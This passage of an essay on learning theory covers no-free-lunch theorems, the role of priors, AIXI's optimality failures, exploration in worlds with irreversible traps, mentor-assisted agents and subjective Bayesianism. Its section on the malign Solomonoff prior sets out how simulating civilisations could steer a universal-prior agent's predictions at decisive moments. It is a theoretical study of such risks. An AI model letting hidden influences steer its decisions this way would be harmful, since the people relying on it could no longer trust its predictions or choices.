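For any rule, each pattern of right and wrong guesses occurs in exactly one of the eight histories. Every rule therefore makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in three and three in one. Averaged evenly over the eight histories, every rule is right half the time, including one that always expects the opposite of what has happened so far.

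In a bandit, if every table of 0/1 rewards is equally likely, every policy also averages a reward on half of its steps.

*The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) states a general version of the no-free-lunch theorems, the main ones of which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. A learner sees the outputs of an unknown function for some inputs and must predict the rest. For any size of error on the unseen inputs, the probability of making that error, summed over all possible functions, is the same for every learner.

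The result holds only for some loss functions, such as one that counts every wrong answer equally. It fails for squared loss, under which some methods do better on average than others. Always giving a probability of 0.5 loses 0.25 every time, while always giving 0 or 1 loses 0.5 on average.

The even average over histories is itself a prior, the fair-coin prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who said it describes a universe in which learning is impossible. Unsurprisingly, all learning methods do equally well there.

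Wolpert rejects this diagnosis. He says he uses the even average as a mathematical tool and doesn't claim that all functions are equally likely or that anyone should believe they are. He also proves a version of the no-free-lunch theorem that averages over all priors instead of all functions. In this version, if one method beats another under some priors, it must do correspondingly worse under the rest. Schurz (2023), in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, replies that an even average over priors is just a uniform prior at a higher level.

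Schurz seems to be right, though his example doesn't quite show it. He spreads belief evenly over the probability of a single binary event, which gives the event a probability of one half. For repeated tosses of one coin, the same even spread yields Laplace's rule, under which past tosses do affect the prediction for the next one. To get Wolpert's result for a sequence, we have to average evenly over all distributions over whole sequences. By symmetry, every sequence then has the same probability, which is the fair-coin prior.

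Sterkenburg and Grünwald make a weaker claim that doesn't rely on an average. For any method that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and another such method does well. A learner that takes A at step 201 does badly if the swap happens, and one that takes B does badly if nothing changes. They conclude that many standard algorithms are better understood as taking two inputs, the data and a model that the user supplies. We can then use learning theory to show that an algorithm makes good use of the model it is given, but not to supply the model.

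Rathmanner and Hutter answer the no-free-lunch theorems by assuming that the world has some structure, without specifying which. This assumption rules out the fair-coin prior, but it doesn't determine which action to take at step 201, because a world in which the rewards swap once is also highly structured.

### Equal averages and unequal risks

The no-free-lunch theorems are compatible with Schurz's. Suppose one method often does slightly worse than another but occasionally does much better. Their average performance over all sequences can be equal, even though only the second ever falls far behind. Wolpert calls this a "head-to-head" difference and agrees that meta-induction has this advantage. But he argues that it gives no reason to prefer meta-induction in standard Bayesian decision theory. A Bayesian compares expected losses, which are equal here under the uniform prior.

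Wolpert also compares cross-validation, which picks the method that does best on held-out data, with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the worst. He shows that under some prior, anti-cross-validation does better than chance and cross-validation does worse. So he rejects the claim that a method like cross-validation must succeed if any method does. Schurz accepts the example but replies that his own theorem covers only methods the meta-inductivist can see. Once anti-cross-validation is one of them, the meta-inductivist will learn to follow it wherever it is best.

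Schurz values meta-induction because it does well in regular worlds and limits the damage in hostile ones. That goal is sensible, but ranking methods by their largest possible shortfall requires first deciding to care more about the worst case than the average, and observed rewards can't justify that decision.

### Planning for the worst case

A maximin learner picks the option whose lowest expected reward across a set of environments is highest. If the set contains every environment, the rule cannot choose between actions, because any of them could give 0. If it contains only "nothing changes" and "swap at 201", A and B each have a worst case of 0. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected reward of 0.5 in both environments, so the learner does that.

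A learner can also use a set of priors, giving a range for the swap probability s instead of a single value. If the range is 0 to 0.2, A has an expected reward of at least 0.8, and the learner takes A. If the range is 0 to 0.6, A's expected reward could be as low as 0.4, and the learner goes back to tossing a coin. The choice depends on where the range ends, even though the learner hasn't named a single prior. A stricter rule recommends an action only if every prior in the set favours it, and with the wider range it recommends neither A nor B.

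Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is a recent theory of learning built on sets of this kind. It addresses the worry that the real world may be too complicated for any hypothesis in a learner's prior to describe completely. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial. For example, it might require A to give a reward with probability at least 0.8 at odd steps and place no constraint on even steps. Such a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the learner looks for the policy with the best worst case. The learner can then benefit from the regular part of the world without modeling the rest.

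In Kosoy's version of the bandit problem, each arm has a fixed set of possible outcome distributions, and an opponent may pick a different one from the set at every step. The learner isn't told the sets, but it is given a class of hypotheses about them that includes the true one, and this class fills part of the prior's role.

A learner with several partial hypotheses may still need a prior over them. Suppose one hypothesis guarantees that A will yield a reward of at least 0.8 at step 201 but guarantees nothing about B, and another does the reverse. If both make the same predictions for the first 200 steps, the observed rewards don't change their relative weights. The guaranteed reward for each action is 0.8 times the weight of the hypothesis that covers it, so the learner takes A only if the first hypothesis started with at least as much weight as the second.

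## Forced exploration in worlds with irreversible mistakes

An agent with the dogmatic prior keeps taking a poor action because it never tests its belief that departing from its policy leads to hell. One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its own expected reward justifies. Some such agents eventually overcome any universal prior, but they do it by trying everything, including actions they can't undo.

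### Strong, weak and average optimality

AIXI is not asymptotically optimal under any universal prior. Asymptotic optimality has several versions, all based on the gap at each step between the best value available after the history so far and the value of the agent's own policy. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defined two of them. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of all the gaps so far shrinks to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever as long as the fraction of steps they affect shrinks to zero. Where chance is involved, both must hold with probability 1. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) used a third version, optimality in mean, which requires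 the expected gap to shrink to zero.

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments if the discount weights are computable. The proof is much like the one for AIXI. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop making long explorations that sacrifice reward, and it then misses any reward that only a later exploration would reach.

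The proof covers only policies that make no random choices, though people have often cited it as a general impossibility. If an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, the expected reward it loses to exploration at each step shrinks to zero, but it never stops exploring because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) used random exploration to build an agent called Inq, which is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, provided its horizon is bounded.

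### How the agents choose when to explore

Most successful designs have the agent explore when it expects to learn something, because exploring at random moments isn't enough in such a broad class of environments. An agent that takes a random action with probability 1/t at step t could miss a feature of the environment that can be observed only at very rare steps.

Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp measures information by the expected change in its posterior weights. If the expected information from the most informative plan exceeds a threshold, the agent follows that plan for a whole horizon. Otherwise it maximizes expected reward, as AIXI does. The threshold falls over time, but the total information to gain is finite under a suitable prior, so the bursts of exploration become rarer.

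In the earlier example, A gave 0.9 and B gave 0.1, but the dogmatic agent was about 99 per cent sure that returning to A led to hell. For simplicity, suppose the only alternative it considers is the ordinary environment without hell. A single trial of A would show which is true, giving an expected 0.08 bits or so of information under the agent's own weights, while more rewards from B would give none. BayesExp therefore tries A as soon as its threshold falls below 0.08 bits, even though it still believes that hell will almost certainly follow.

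Thompson sampling reaches the same result by chance. In the version that Leike and colleagues studied, the agent draws an environment, acts as if it were the true one for a whole horizon, and then draws again. In the example, it draws the environment without hell about once in 101 draws. If each draw lasts 44 steps, the agent spends an average of about 4,400 steps on B before it tries A.

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment. The true environment keeps some posterior weight, so the agent keeps drawing it. If another environment wrongly predicts a better outcome, the agent will eventually draw that one too, test the prediction and refute it. Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal, though, because a bad draw commits the agent to a whole horizon of exploration, and in some environments this makes its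 value fall noticeably below the optimum infinitely often. Inq avoids the problem by deciding again at every step whether to continue. It completes a ten-step expedition only if it happens to choose that expedition at ten separate steps.

| Agent | Standard it meets in all computable environments | Condition on the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Weak | Grows more slowly than the agent's age |
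| Thompson sampling | In mean | None |
| Inq | Strong | Bounded |

(Cohen and his co-authors also list Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but the 2016 paper leaves that question open.)

A horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age helped the Bayesian agent in ergodic processes. But Lattimore and Hutter show that with the discount weights 1/(k(k + 1)), which produce such a horizon, no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. To detect some hidden rewards, the agent would have to explore in bursts so long that its average performance would fall short of optimal.

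Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp's guarantee doesn't depend on the universal machine. In this sense forced exploration does overcome a bad prior, but only in the long run. The theorems give no rate of convergence, so they don't limit how long a bad prior can keep reducing the agent's reward, and they don't determine which action to take at step 201.

Exploration can lose a lot of reward even when the prior is good. Leike and colleagues describe a set of arms in which the first always gives slightly less than 1, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. If the first arm gives 0.99 and each of 1,000 others is equally likely to be the best, a Bayesian learner with a discount factor of 0.9 takes the first arm and gets 0.01 less per step than the best arm would give. A Thompson sampler tries about 500 arms, on average, before it finds the best one.

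### Two doors

In the dogmatic example, hell didn't exist, so BayesExp and the Thompson sampler both went on to collect 0.9 after trying A. If hell had existed, they would have lost all their future reward by trying A.

Suppose an agent must open one of two doors. In the first world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 for ever and the right door to a reward of 0 for ever. In the second world, the doors are reversed. An agent that opens the left door with probability q has a value of q in the first world and 1 − q in the second, so no policy can guarantee more than 0.5 in both worlds. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

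When an agent could switch after a bad first step, it lost only that step. Here it cannot switch, and opening a door is the only way to find out what is behind it, so the agent learns this too late to use it. An agent that maximizes expected reward opens the left door if its prior gives the first world more than half the weight, and being more willing to explore cannot replace that judgement.

The problem is worse if the agent has a safe alternative. Suppose there is only one door, which leads to a reward of either 1 or 0 at every step for ever, and the agent can stay outside and collect 0.6 at every step. If it assigns probability p to the good outcome, its expected reward per step is p if it opens the door and 0.6 if it stays. It should open the door only if p is above 0.6, whatever its discount fraction. For the bandit arm with the same rewards, the threshold fell towards zero as the learner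 became more patient, because a failed trial took up only one step.

An asymptotically optimal agent must open this door even if p is one in a million. If the door is good, an agent that stays outside forever has a gap of 0.4 at every step, which violates all three versions of the standard. So in that world it must eventually open the door with probability 1. But the two worlds look identical from outside, so it must also open the door in the bad world.

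The agent then gets 0 forever but still meets the standard, because the gap compares its policy with the best policy from the agent's current position. Behind the bad door every policy gets 0, so the gap is 0. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this in 2011 and thought it seemed unavoidable for learning in environments with traps. Regret is measured from the first step, so it would grow by 0.6 at every step after the door closed.

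### A theorem about curiosity

The one-door argument extends to almost anything an agent could try. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a theorem with two conditions:

1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all environments with computable probabilities, and the true environment belongs to that class.
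2. The true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1, the value of nearly maximal reward for ever.

Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could follow a particular computable plan for a fixed number of steps and cause the event with at least some fixed probability. A similar theorem covers weakly optimal agents, but it requires the situation to recur at a positive fraction of all steps.

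The proof first shows that the agent tries everything. Suppose it has carried out some plan seven times and gained nothing. Some computable environment would have produced the same history but gives a reward of 1 forever once the agent makes an eighth attempt. An agent that kept getting the chance to make that attempt but never did would fail the standard in that environment. The same reasoning applies to every later attempt.

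If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and a less than 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000. The chance of survival approaches zero as the number of attempts grows.

The second condition is there because an agent that already receives nearly maximal reward has no reason to look for something better. But Cohen and colleagues note that the known agents, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq, keep trying everything even if they can reach heaven, so the condition doesn't protect them.

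"Incapacitated" in the paper's title means that the agent can no longer reach its own destruction. An agent could satisfy the theorem harmlessly, for example by putting a permanent fence around the only cliff. Cohen and colleagues accept that a chess program isn't incapacitated just because it can't destroy itself, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of capacity to become unable to destroy itself. That seems plausible, since so many useful tools are also dangerous, but it is a judgement about our world that the proof doesn't establish.

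One author recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from a sufficient height would enable him to fly. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out for the rest of his life. AIXI may likewise stop exploring because the risk no longer seems worth taking, and the paper calls this reasonable behaviour. Orseau's result, that AIXI can miss a better option for ever, then looks more like a consequence of caution than a design flaw.

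### A supervised learning phase

In a 2015 online discussion of Leike and Hutter's paper, one commenter proposed a learning phase in which a human operator overrides the agent's controls and forces it to try various actions. The commenter expected all universal priors to lead to the same result if the phase was long enough, though an absurd prior would need an extremely long phase.

This would certainly work on the dogmatic agent in the example, since a single forced trial of A would free it.

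Another commenter asked how the operator would know that the agent had explored enough. Suppose the agent's prior gives a large weight to a world just like ours, except that lots of good things happen if the sun blows up. No operator would force the agent to blow up the sun to test this. The hypothesis therefore keeps its weight relative to the ordinary view of the world, and the agent may act on it once the learning phase ends.

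In a milder version of the problem, only the date is unusual. The hypothesis is that an agent goes to hell only if it departs from the policy after step 1,000,000. A learning phase that ends at that step cannot test this hypothesis, just as the two-action record could not test for the swap at step 201. A longer phase would refute it. Since the prior weights sum to 1, the total weight on all the later dates shrinks towards zero as the phase gets longer. The first commenter is therefore right about hypotheses of this kind, provided the operator knows roughly how long to continue, but a longer phase does not help in the case of the sun.

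The same exchange included a suggestion that the agent explore at some minimum rate whatever its prior, since a rate that works for ordinary priors might be easier to find than a prior that can be trusted to explore sensibly. The reply was a case from physics in which two theories fit every observation so far, and an experiment could tell them apart but would destroy the universe if the first theory were true. Whether anybody should run the experiment depends on how probable the first theory is. An agent with a good prior would explore the right amount without being forced, and a bad prior could make it explore too much as easily as too little.

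I think the reply is correct. In the single-door example, the agent should open the door if p is above 0.6 and leave it shut otherwise, so an exploration rule that ignores p will be wrong either when p is above 0.6 or when it is below. The critic agreed that a learning phase would help if somebody found priors that reliably become good after a known amount of forced exploration, but knew of no such proposal.

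### Assuming that every mistake can be repaired

Guarantees about an agent's whole life require further knowledge about the world. One option is to assume that the world contains no traps. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible for a while and then switches to the best policy ends up almost as well placed as one that always followed it, with the difference shrinking to zero over time. In a recoverable environment with well-behaved discount weights, the average regret per step of any agent that is optimal in mean shrinks to zero.

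This assumption is strong, especially if the discount factor is fixed at a value such as 0.9, because the horizon then never grows and the agent must recover faster and faster as it ages. A growing horizon makes the assumption easier to meet by giving the agent more time to repair the damage. In both cases, the agent can't safely test the assumption, because it could only prove it false by making a mistake it can't recover from.

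### Learning from a mentor

An agent can learn from a mentor about dangers it couldn't safely explore itself. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot from watching and otherwise maximizes expected reward. If Mentee's horizon is bounded and its prior gives some weight to the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, the probability that it hands over control shrinks to zero, and in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor would.

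Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where an agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, while handing over control at about 7 per cent of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. The comparison is a little unfair to them because only Mentee had help from someone who knew the map, although providing that help is the mentor's purpose.

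Mentee's guarantee has the same weakness as asymptotic optimality. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the agent's present situation, so an agent in a trap can meet the guarantee by doing as well as a mentor would in the same trap. Cohen and colleagues say that only the exploration is safe, and that Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing reward because it generalized wrongly.

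Plaut and colleagues close this gap by comparing the agent with a mentor who started from the same place and made every decision, so the comparison credits a mentor who would have avoided the trap. They prove that both the average regret per step and the share of steps at which the agent asks for help can shrink to zero, even with irreversible mistakes and infinitely many possible states.

An earlier result by Vanessa Kosoy assumes a finite number of states and hypotheses, but it shows that an agent can learn to outperform a mediocre mentor, provided the mentor never takes an unsafe action and always has some chance of taking the best one.

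An agent with access to a mentor also needs some way to decide when to ask for help, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out. Plaut and colleagues give the agent a measure of distance between situations and assume that what it learns in one carries over to others nearby. This measure partly serves as a prior, although they describe the agent as starting with no prior knowledge of the environment. In the two-action record, for instance, a measure that puts step 201 far from step 200 would make A's hundred rewards irrelevant to the next choice.

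The assumption also helps less when situations take more numbers to describe. With n numbers, the bound on total regret over T steps grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 when n is 1 and about 530,000 when n is 10.

### Knowing when to do nothing

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider an agent with no mentor. At each step, the agent sees a new case and either applies an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always earns a reward of 0 and reveals nothing. Applying the policy earns at most 1 but could do unlimited damage. The agent knows that abstaining is safe and that the policy does some good in the most familiar case. The reward for applying the policy changes only gradually as cases become less familiar.

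Suppose the policy earns 0.5 in the most familiar case, and the reward changes by at most 0.1 for each unit of distance from it. Within a distance of 5, applying the policy can't cause an expected loss. At a distance of 30, the expected loss is at most 2.5, which may be worth accepting for the information gained if many steps remain. At a distance of 10,000, the expected loss could be nearly 1,000.

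Liaw and Plaut therefore let the agent experiment only within a trusted region, which is larger when the agent has more steps left. They prove that the average regret per step shrinks to zero if the cases come independently from one fixed distribution. They also prove that an agent that always applies the policy to its first case, however strange, can have infinite expected regret.

The other negative result resembles the closed-door example. Suppose that in a run of T steps, every case lies at distance T. The policy might earn 1 each time, or it might lose an amount proportional to T each time. The agent can't find out which without risking the loss, but if it always abstains, it may miss a reward of 1 at every step.

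## Whether dependence on the prior is a defect

An agent that can't safely test a belief has to act on the weights it started with. Some people think this counts against universal induction, while others think every learner is in the same position and nobody should have expected otherwise. They often talk past each other, because the dispute runs together three claims:

- Some prior is needed, because a record of rewards doesn't determine the next action.
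- No prior is uniquely correct.
- All priors are equally good, so nobody can criticise a learner's prior as long as it is coherent.

Someone could accept that a prior is needed and still believe that one prior is right for everybody. Even someone who denies this could think that some priors are terrible, just as a doctor can consider some diets harmful without believing that there is one correct diet.

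### A promise that failed

The case for calling the dependence a defect starts from what supporters of universal induction claimed for it. Hutter presented AIXI as parameter-free. Sterkenburg quotes a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, according to which Solomonoff's proposal "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. Disagreement between priors seriously undermines a theory's claim to be objective, but it is no problem for a subjective Bayesian, who says from the start that the prior is a personal assumption.

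Leike and Hutter found a problem with every known sense in which a policy could be optimal. A policy can be optimal in the true environment only if its designer knows that environment in advance. Every policy is Pareto optimal, and which policy has the highest Legg-Hutter score depends on the universal Turing machine used to define it. A Bayesian agent will approach the best possible value in every environment of a class if any policy can, but no policy can do so in the class of all computable environments. AIXI also fails weak asymptotic optimality. They concluded that no nontrivial, non-subjective optimality result for AIXI remains.

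Leike and Hutter attribute dependence on the prior to a shortage of time. An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, when it knows least and relies most on its prior. It may then never gather the data that would correct the prior.

Inq later met the strong standard, which they had marked as impossible, but the verdict on AIXI stands.

A sceptical reader remarked that bad priors were already known to lead to bad decisions, but many people had thought universal priors were an exception because they give some weight to everything. Leike and Hutter's results are strong evidence against the idea that universality picks out a uniquely correct prior. They don't show that an agent could do without a prior, or that all universal priors are equally good. Leike and Hutter call the machines behind the indifference and dogmatic priors unnatural, and they leave open what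 a good standard of optimality would be.

### Wyeth's defence

Cole Wyeth, who works on the theory of AIXI, accepts these theorems but doesn't think they count against it. Any machine makes some ideas short to express and others long, so the choice of machine puts some knowledge into the prior. Wyeth finds this unsurprising, and thinks an agent is behaving reasonably when it declines a test it judges too risky. AIXI also learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, so people can correct its mistakes by supplying a suitable record of actions and results instead of leaving it to find out for itself.

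(Wyeth first billed this defence, written in 2025, as a rebuttal of nearly all criticisms of AIXI. Wyeth later called that a drastic overstatement and now thinks that many of the criticisms are roughly correct but not formal enough.)

A record of one good reward from going back to A would free the dogmatic agent, just as a forced trial would. The point about risk is harder to assess. Wyeth is right that refusing a test isn't a mistake in itself, but this doesn't defend the prior that made the test look dangerous. A careful walker who refuses to eat an unidentified mushroom and the dogmatic agent that refuses to go back to A both expect the harm to outweigh the benefit, and both have calculated correctly. Anyone who thinks only the walker is sensible must be comparing what the two believe would happen.

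### Beliefs that no safe data can test

Somebody has to take an action before there can be a record of it. This is a problem for beliefs about irreversible actions, such as the belief that good things would happen if the sun blew up.

People form sensible opinions about things nobody has tried. A physicist can make an educated guess about an extreme experiment from the results of milder ones. But how much the physicist can learn from those results depends on how the prior connects them to the extreme case.

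Suppose a learner can safely test a small dose of a drug, but a large dose might be fatal. It initially gives the small dose a one-half chance of being harmless. It assigns weight λ to a "linked" hypothesis, under which the large dose is harmless exactly when the small one is, and weight 1 − λ to a "separate" hypothesis, under which the large dose has a one-half chance of being harmless whatever the small dose does.

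The small dose turns out to be harmless. Both hypotheses gave this result a probability of one half, so λ stays the same. The chance that the large dose is harmless is now

λ + (1 − λ)/2.

The probability that the large dose is safe is 0.95 if λ = 0.9 and 0.55 if λ = 0.1. A learner that requires a 90 per cent chance of safety would take the large dose in the first case but not in the second. If the small dose has the same effect every time, repeating the test won't change λ. Results from other drugs might, if the learner expects drugs to resemble one another. But that expectation is also part of its prior, and somebody would have had to take large doses of the other drugs to produce those results.

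Wyeth's remedy therefore covers false beliefs that people can test with acceptable losses. For other beliefs, the defence shows only that the agent acts well given its prior, which the critics never denied. But the critics can't name an agent that does better in general, because an agent that ran every test would eventually run a fatal one.

### The malign prior

The bad priors so far all came from somebody who set out to build them. In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that an ordinary universal prior might go wrong without any such help. The argument, which Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, develops at length, goes roughly like this:

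1. A universal prior weights programs by their length and ignores how long they take to run. Some fairly short programs therefore simulate whole universes.
2. Civilisations may develop in some of those universes and work out that people elsewhere use a universal prior to make important decisions.
3. Such a civilisation could run copies of the history those people have seen, and make the copies depart from it just when a decision depends on the prediction.
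4. Until then, the copies fit the record as well as the real history does. If the copies have more weight, the prior predicts the departure, and the civilisation has influenced the decision.

This resembles the swap at step 201, except that nobody needs to write that number into the program. The simulators would choose step 201 because something important depended on it.

The argument works only if the copies have enough weight. A program for the real history must specify the laws of physics, the starting conditions and where in the universe to look. A program for a copy could use the same laws, different starting conditions and a location inside the simulators' computers. It wouldn't need to describe the computers, because they would develop from the starting conditions. A trillion copies would together outweigh the real history unless each copy's program was at least 40 bits longer. But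 specifying one of a trillion copies takes about 40 bits, so their total weight depends largely on how hard it is to locate the copies in the first place.

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) recalls once thinking that the scenario in the argument wouldn't really be an attack. If a universal prior gives serious weight to the possibility of being in a simulation, perhaps people should too. Wyeth also thought that different simulators would push predictions in different directions, and that each step without a departure from the real history would count against them all. One answer is that the simulators could keep starting new copies from the latest point in the real history to replace the refuted ones.

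The bound on total loss limits how long this could go on. All the restarted copies are in the prior from the beginning, and the weights can't sum to more than 1. If the program for the real history has 1,000 bits, a learner can wrongly think a departure from that history more likely than not at most 1,000 times. A learner that only predicts will therefore recover. But simulators could choose carefully when those errors happen, and an agent that acts on even one of them may not be able to recover.

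Wyeth now finds Christiano's argument plausible, but regards it as a needlessly complicated example of how bad priors can prevent exploration. For instance, an agent might put most of its weight on simulators who will end all its rewards if it ever goes back to A. This is the same threat as hell in the dogmatic prior, with simulators added to explain it. Wyeth's description fits an agent that chooses its own data, but it fits less well when the learner only predicts, because the malign prior can then cause errors without any lack of exploration.

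David Matolcsi says in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the worry doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), he argues that simulated minds could greatly outnumber real ones even if an advanced civilisation has only a one-in-a-billion chance of spending a billionth of its resources on simulating them. He thinks that every formal prior he knows of has this problem. If he is right, agreeing on a natural machine wouldn't guarantee a good prior.

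### Induction from assumptions

Subjective Bayesians never accepted the idea of an objective prior. They hold that induction is justified only relative to the assumptions in the prior, a position that Sterkenburg, drawing on the philosopher Simon Huttegger, calls the "Bayesian establishment view". Colin Howson emphasised that these assumptions must be restrictive, meaning that they suit some circumstances and not others. For example, a learner that assumes fixed success rates will do well on a bandit problem but badly when the rewards keep swapping.

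Howson thought that this solved Hume's problem. According to de Canson's *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem* (2025), Howson took the problem to be "characterising soundness for inductive inferences". The prior then serves as a premise, which logic doesn't have to supply.

De Canson argues that this solution fails by Howson's own standards. On de Canson's reading, the problem is how people should amend the system they use to meet the world when they encounter something new. Howson's answer is conditionalisation, or updating by Bayes' rule. De Canson thinks this answer depends on a common but mistaken assumption about justification.

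The basic betting argument concerns beliefs that a person holds at one time, so the updating rule needs further support. Suppose a learner starts with flat priors on fixed success rates, sees the two-action record, and then announces that B has a 99 per cent chance of success. Its beliefs were coherent before it saw the record and may still be coherent afterwards. To object to the change, we need a rule that connects the two sets of beliefs. Huttegger includes such a rule among the core principles of Bayesianism, but Howson didn't. Without such a rule, the prior and the record together don't settle what the learner should expect at step 201.

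De Canson criticizes the claim that reasoning from a prior gives induction the justification it needs. This criticism is no reason to think that there is a uniquely correct prior. Sterkenburg mentions it but leaves it aside because he needs only the claim that no prior is universal.

De Canson accepts in *Why Subjectivism?* that most philosophers have rejected radical subjectivism, but argues that the dispute is about what kind of thing rationality is. If calling a prior rational means only that it breaks no rule, a subjectivist can call it rational and still think it a very bad prior to have. The common criticism that subjectivists treat all priors as equally good can be answered this way.

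### Why a ranking beats fit alone

Gilboa and Samuelson go further and argue that effective learning requires subjective judgement. In one of their examples, Lisa and Sally check whether a bus runs in successive twelve-hour periods and see the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Sally expects the pattern to continue. Lisa refuses to use any judgement beyond the data, so in each period she picks at random from the many theories that fit and learns nothing from her observations.

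Gilboa and Samuelson's theorem concerns an agent that predicts 0s and 1s, and whose payoff is its long-run share of correct predictions. If the true process is on the agent's countable list of deterministic theories, and the list can fit any finite record, the payoff is 1/2 when the agent chooses theories by fit alone and 1 when it also uses a suitable ranking. The ranking can follow simplicity, elegance or anything else, as long as only finitely many theories rank level with or above each one. Gilboa and Samuelson call such a ranking subjective because it doesn't depend on the data.

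Judgement matters even more when the data are noisy. Suppose each outcome has a 10 per cent chance of differing from what the true theory predicts. The true theory will be wrong about one time in ten, while some other theory on the list will have fitted every outcome so far by luck. An agent that insists on the best fit will discard the true theory and keep switching between theories that fit by luck. It does better if it accepts any theory that has been right nearly 90 per cent of the time and uses its ranking to choose among those. Statisticians prefer a simple curve to one that passes through every point for a similar reason.

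A ranking of theories and some tolerance for error aren't always enough for an agent to predict well. Suppose the true theory always predicts 1 and is right 90 per cent of the time. The agent follows the highest-ranked theory that has been right at least 80 per cent of the time. Ten rivals rank above the true theory. At each step, the highest-ranked qualifying rival predicts 0 and the others predict 1. At least nine of the ten therefore agree with the true theory at each step, so in the long run their average score is at least 81 per cent and at least one of them qualifies. The agent then keeps following a rival that predicts 0, and is right only one time in ten.

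Gilboa and Samuelson fix this by having the agent prefer theories whose scores have stayed high over a long period. As the agent becomes stricter about both fit and consistency, without demanding more accuracy than the noise allows, its success rate approaches 90 per cent. The agent can find the right tolerance by tracking how often it switches theories, since constant switching is a sign that it is demanding too close a fit.

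At least in the deterministic case, the agent can also protect itself if the true process isn't on its list. Whenever its average score falls noticeably below one half, it guesses at random until the score recovers. In the long run it then does at least as well as the agent that uses only fit, and better if the true process is on the list.

One could object that choosing evenhandedly between 0 and 1 is a subjective choice too, because it leads to the same predictions as the fair-coin prior, and so the theorem really compares two kinds of prior. This seems correct, but it strengthens the case that some prior is needed.

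The theorem gives less guidance on which prior to use. An agent that ranks the swap at step 201 first will also have a long-run average payoff of 1, because one wrong prediction doesn't affect that average. Gilboa and Samuelson also leave experiments out of their analysis. The dogmatic prior gives every environment in its class some weight, so a ranking by weight meets their condition, yet an agent that acts on this prior can stay with B forever. The choice of ranking can therefore permanently affect an agent that acts, even though many rankings eventually work equally well for a learner that only predicts.

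### A prior as a measure of concern

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, asks in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009) what the weights in a prior stand for. Before any observations, they should express total ignorance, but any definite set of weights contains some information. A universal prior, for example, contains information about its user's choice of machine. Evolution may have built useful information into human brains, but evolution works rather like a learner, so its own starting weights need explaining too.

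The weights could be beliefs about which possible world is real, if only one is. If all of them are real, the weights could be beliefs about which one a person is in, or could measure how real each world is. Dai leans towards a different reading, in which all possible worlds are real and the weights measure how much a person cares about each. The weights are still arbitrary, but people are usually allowed to have arbitrary values.

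A person's choices can't show which probabilities and utilities they hold, because expected value depends only on the product of the two, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other. Suppose there are two possible worlds at step 201. In the first, nothing changes and A gives the reward. In the second, the rewards swap and B gives it. A third option, C, gives 0.6 of the reward in either world.

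| | Prior: no change, swap | Utility of a reward: no change, swap | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1, 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Learner 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.8, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Learner 3 | 0.1, 0.9 | 9, 1/9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Learner 3 is 90 per cent sure of a swap but hardly cares what happens if there is one. All three learners take A, and they would agree about every other choice involving these two worlds. They would still agree after seeing new evidence. If they saw something twice as likely with a swap as without one, the ratio of A's value to B's would fall from 9 to 4.5 for all three.

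The same ambiguity affects ordinary bets. Matolcsi points out that ten dollars isn't worth much during hyperinflation. Suppose someone gives hyperinflation a 10 per cent chance and thinks it would cut the value of a dollar by 90 per cent. They would be indifferent between receiving $1 if there is no hyperinflation and receiving $90 if there is. An observer who assumed that a dollar is worth the same either way would conclude that they give hyperinflation only about a 1 per cent chance.

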